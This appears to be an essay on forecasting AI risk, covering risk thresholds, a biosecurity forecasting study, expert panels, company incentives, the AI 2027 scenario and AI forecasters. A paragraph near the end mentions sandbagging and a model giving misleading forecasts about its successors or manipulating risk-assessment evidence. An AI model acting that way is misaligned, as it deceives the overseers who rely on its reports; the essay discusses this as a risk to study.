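Regulators of nuclear power and aviation set limits on the probability of an accident. For AI, such a limit might be a 1 in 10,000 chance per year of an accident that kills a thousand people. In *Risk Thresholds for Frontier AI* (2024), Leonie Koessler, Jonas Schuett and Markus Anderljung recommend that companies use these limits to help decide where to set their capability thresholds, but rely mainly on the capability thresholds when making decisions about a particular model, because estimates of AI risk are still too unreliable.

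This requires somebody to estimate how much a capability adds to the risk. The Forecasting Research Institute did so for biological weapons in a study published in 2025. It asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters for the annual chance that people would cause an epidemic that killed more than 100,000, whether deliberately or by accident. It also asked how the chance would change if AI matched a top team of virologists on a test of practical laboratory problems. These were the experts' median answers:

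| Situation | Chance per year |
|---|---|
| Without the new AI capability | 0.3% |
| AI matches the virologists | 1.5% |
| AI matches the virologists, with safeguards | 0.4% |

The safeguards included screening orders for synthetic DNA and protecting AI models against misuse. Without them, the capability adds 1.2 percentage points. Since each such epidemic kills at least 100,000 people, this is an expected loss of at least 1,200 lives a year:

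0.012 × 100,000 = 1,200

A government with a limit of 0.5% a year could use these figures to set a trigger, allowing a model that matched the virologists only if the safeguards were in place. It could also compare the cost of the safeguards with the number of lives they were likely to save, which it cannot do with a grade of "High".

It will take a long time to learn from experience whether the figures are right. If the true risk were 1.5% a year, there would be an 86% chance of a decade without such an epidemic. If it were 0.3%, the chance would be 97%, so a decade without one would be only weak evidence for the lower figure.

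One of the study's forecasts was soon tested. Most of the experts expected AI to match the virologists only after 2030, but when the institute and SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, tested existing models, they found that OpenAI's o3 had apparently reached that level by April 2025. A government that had made this capability the trigger for its safeguards would have acted on time, about five years earlier than if it had relied on the experts' dates. This is good evidence for using if-then commitments rather than predictions of when a danger will arrive.

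An AI's good test score does not show that an amateur using it could make a virus. In a randomised trial in the summer of 2025, 153 novices attempted the kinds of laboratory tasks needed to produce a virus. About 5% of those with AI completed the core tasks, compared with about 7% of those who had only the internet, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The models in that trial are now far out of date, so the trial is weak evidence about the risk today. But it suggests that the experts may have overestimated how much risk the test score implied, even though they underestimated how soon AI would achieve it.

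The institute's chief executive says experts and superforecasters have given fairly close estimates of biological risks from AI. In the 2022 tournament, their estimates of the risk of extinction from AI differed by a factor of eight. General beliefs about how fragile the world is may influence forecasts less when the question is about a specific capability over a single year.

### What expert panels expect from AI

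The institute also runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which has regularly surveyed more than 300 computer scientists, economists, AI company staff and policy specialists since 2025. In the first results, the median expert expected AI to be as important by 2040 as electricity or the car. On average, the experts gave about a one-in-three chance that it would matter more, on the scale of the Industrial Revolution.

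The chief executive wrote in 2026 that few experts in industry or policy predicted changes as large as those that leaders of AI companies talk about. He had hoped to test the two views against each other, and plans to recruit more people who expect rapid change. He was also "underwhelmed" by how well typical experts and superforecasters had predicted AI's abilities, which they often underestimated. The institute is using the panel's record to look for individuals who forecast more accurately. Their forecasts may prove more useful than the median, but only once they have beaten it on new questions, because some people in any large group will have been right by luck.

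Predictions of when AI will match humans depend heavily on how the question defines this. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a RAND report (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), compares two answers from a large 2023 survey of AI researchers. The median date by which machines would outperform humans at every task was 2047, 13 years earlier than in a survey a year before. The median date for the full automation of labour was 2116, 48 years earlier than before. Full automation also requires employers to adopt the machines, but that hardly seems enough to explain the 69-year gap. Even for a single definition, how surveyors frame the question can move the answer by 10–15 years.

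Sarma and colleagues therefore advise governments to prepare for several possible futures and to agree on signs that would make them reconsider, such as AI doing more than half of AI research. They also think officials neglect forecasts partly because officials cannot tell from a 20% chance of an event whether their actions would change that chance. To address this, they recommend conditional forecasts linked to actual policy choices, as do Karger and colleagues.

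### Why companies may shade their forecasts

AI companies know things about their unreleased models that outside forecasters cannot, so their estimates ought to be the most valuable. But the companies also have several reasons to distort those estimates.

A company that expects human-level AI within two years can tell investors that enormous profits are close. It would struggle to justify a new data centre if it expected human-level AI in 2050. A forecast of danger can make a company's product seem powerful and the company seem responsible, but it also invites regulation and lawsuits. In November 2026, Public Citizen and other nonprofits sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division to block further development of the most advanced models, as Claims Journal reported in *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026). The suit cites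 company leaders' warnings that the technology could threaten humanity. Whatever the court decides, lawyers now have a reason to advise executives not to disclose their estimates.

A candid forecast also helps competitors. If a company reveals that its models are about to automate most of its research, its rivals learn that this is possible and how far behind they are. Sarma and colleagues note that companies may be reluctant to share measurements of how far AI is automating AI research because they fear competitors, regulators or damage to their reputations. They suggest that companies agree to share these measurements jointly, or that governments arrange the sharing.

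A forecast made under these pressures may still be honest. People who expect AI to arrive soon are more likely to found AI companies, so founders would forecast early dates even if they ignored their investors. An independent body could reduce the pressure by surveying employees of all the companies anonymously and publishing only the combined answers. No single company would reveal its position, and a plaintiff could not quote the result against a named executive. The survey would still reflect the views of people who chose to work on AI.

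### AI 2027

The best-known attempt to influence policy with an AI forecast is *AI 2027*, which Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, and four co-authors published in April 2025. It describes a fictional American company that automates its own research during 2027 and has superintelligent AI by the end of the year, with China close behind. In one ending, the company and the government keep racing, and AI kills nearly everyone in 2030. In the other, they slow down in time to keep control of the AI.

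Vice-President J.D. Vance told the columnist Ross Douthat in May 2025 that he had read the story. When Douthat asked whether the United States would pause if AI became too dangerous, Vance replied that he did not know, because China might not pause too. Although he had read a vivid forecast of shared disaster, he still saw a race that the United States could not safely leave.

In early 2026 the forecasters graded their predictions for 2025 and found that AI had progressed at about 65% of the pace in the story. The story takes about 32 months to go from publication to superintelligence, so at 65% of the pace it would take about 49 months and end in spring 2029. This estimate assumes a constant pace, but the story depends on AI speeding up its own development. In August 2026, Anthropic reported signs that its models' ability to do automated research was accelerating, according to Axios.

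Many readers took the title of AI 2027 for a firm prediction. When the story appeared, Kokotajlo's median date for the kind of AI it describes was already 2028, and 2027 was closer to the year he thought most likely. In 2025 the group moved its dates later, and in 2026 it moved them partly back. Forecasters normally make such revisions, but because a story can have only one date, critics can present them as failures.

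As with the 2022 tournament, the forecasters' record on AI's abilities is weak evidence about whether they are right about the story's endings. The story's lasting value may be as a scenario that officials can plan for, which is how Sarma and colleagues recommend using forecasts.

### Has the money bought better decisions?

The trader who wants charitable donors to stop funding forecasting argues that people have been looking for problems to solve with a tool they enjoy using. He points out that other charities can show results, such as freeing hens from cages or saving people from malaria. He also thinks donors would pay for teams to answer important questions, instead of funding one platform after another, if forecasts were valuable.

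The chief executive of the Forecasting Research Institute agrees that the results have fallen far short of his hopes, and that it is still hard to connect forecasts of policies to actual decisions. But he says the institute has informed AI companies' policies on dangerous capabilities, advised senior American national security officials and briefed the Congressional Budget Office, among others. Most of the details are confidential.

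There is one public example of forecasts influencing a decision. Forecasters in the 2022 tournament expected AI to reach top scores on most existing tests within a few years, and the scores turned out not to explain why people disagreed about AI's dangers. This partly inspired the funder Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, to pay for better tests. However, a decision by a charitable funder that already supported forecasting is very different from restraint by a government or an AI company.

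Forecasts can also influence policies without improving them. One reader replied that the companies' policies are poor, so shaping them is no achievement, and that superforecasters who underestimate the danger might have made them worse. The chief executive answered that most of this work was on biological and cyber risks, where superforecasters and experts broadly agree. The trader added that someone whose job depends on forecasting is likely to overrate it. This is a fair point, but it doesn't show that the claims are false.

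Forecasting could be worth the money even if it changed only a small share of spending decisions. Another participant in the debate knew of organisations that together spend more than $100 billion a year and were interested in forecasts. If forecasts moved 0.1% of that to uses twice as valuable, the gain would be worth $100 million a year, about as much as donors have spent on forecasting in total. The trader distrusts arguments that multiply a small percentage by a large sum, because people are bad at estimating small percentages. He is right to ask for evidence, since nobody has measured what share of this spending forecasts would move.

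Two kinds of evidence could show whether forecasts change decisions. An independent reviewer could examine the confidential cases and publish how many decisions changed and how the decision-makers explain the change. Donors have already seen some of these cases, but they may not want to find that they wasted their money. For routine decisions, an agency could run an experiment in which officials write down their plans and a random half of them then receive a forecast. If those officials changed their plans more often than the others, the forecasts had an effect, and later results would show whether the changes were improvements.

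Decisions about existential risk are too rare for an experiment comparing officials who receive forecasts with officials who don't. If five of 100 officials with forecasts changed their plans, and two of 100 without forecasts did, the difference could easily be luck, and no government makes even 200 decisions about AI treaties. Officials could instead record beforehand what they would do if the forecast probability were 1%, 5% or 20%. If they would do the same in all three cases, the forecast is not worth buying. If their plans differ, everyone could later check whether they followed them.

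### Could rivals trust the same AI forecaster?

AI systems have caught up with superforecasters on the institute's benchmark and taken half of the top ten places in a public contest. The chief executive expects them to make good forecasts more than a hundred times cheaper. An official could ask an AI system the exact question that matters, give it confidential documents and get a full explanation of its forecast. AI systems can also answer thousands of conditional questions, which could show where two governments' views differ.

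Because AI can answer so many questions, researchers can also test it more thoroughly than they can test any person. If it gave a 1% chance to each of 10,000 independent events, about 100 should happen if its forecasts were well calibrated, and 200 would be clear evidence that it was overconfident. Narayanan and Kapoor's complaint that nobody can check forecasts of rare events would then be weaker for rare but ordinary events, but it would still apply to human extinction, for which AI has no more past cases than people do.

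Rival governments would also have reason to doubt a forecaster built in one country, because it might favour that country in ways that tests on ordinary questions didn't reveal. China would be unlikely to accept an American company's estimate of how dangerous Chinese AI is, and the United States would be just as wary of a Chinese company's estimate of American AI. The companies that build the best forecasters also stand to gain or lose from the forecasts. Sarma and colleagues recommend that forecasting institutions be independent of the organisations whose futures they predict, but they used models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic to draft most of their own report, which human researchers then checked and revised.

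A further problem arises when AI models forecast questions about AI itself. OpenAI studies "sandbagging", in which a model performs differently in tests than in real use. A model that did this could give honest forecasts about elections but misleading ones about the danger of its successors. Anthropic warns that AI may eventually do much of the analysis behind its risk assessments, and recommends that companies then consider whether AI has manipulated much of the evidence.

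Two governments could avoid some of these problems by each choosing its own AI system and running it on its own computers, instead of relying on a single forecaster. They would first agree on the questions and the public evidence. They could then test the systems on the same events for a year or two and publish the scores. When the systems disagreed, analysts could change one piece of evidence at a time to find out why, much as the three asteroid centres traced their differences to particular observations.

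Agreement between the systems would still be weaker evidence than agreement between the centres. AI models learn from many of the same texts, including the published estimates of extinction risk, so two models may both give 3% because that figure was in their training data. But the governments would not need an exact figure. If both systems' estimates were clearly above a trigger the governments had already agreed on, each government could act without having to accept the other's forecaster.
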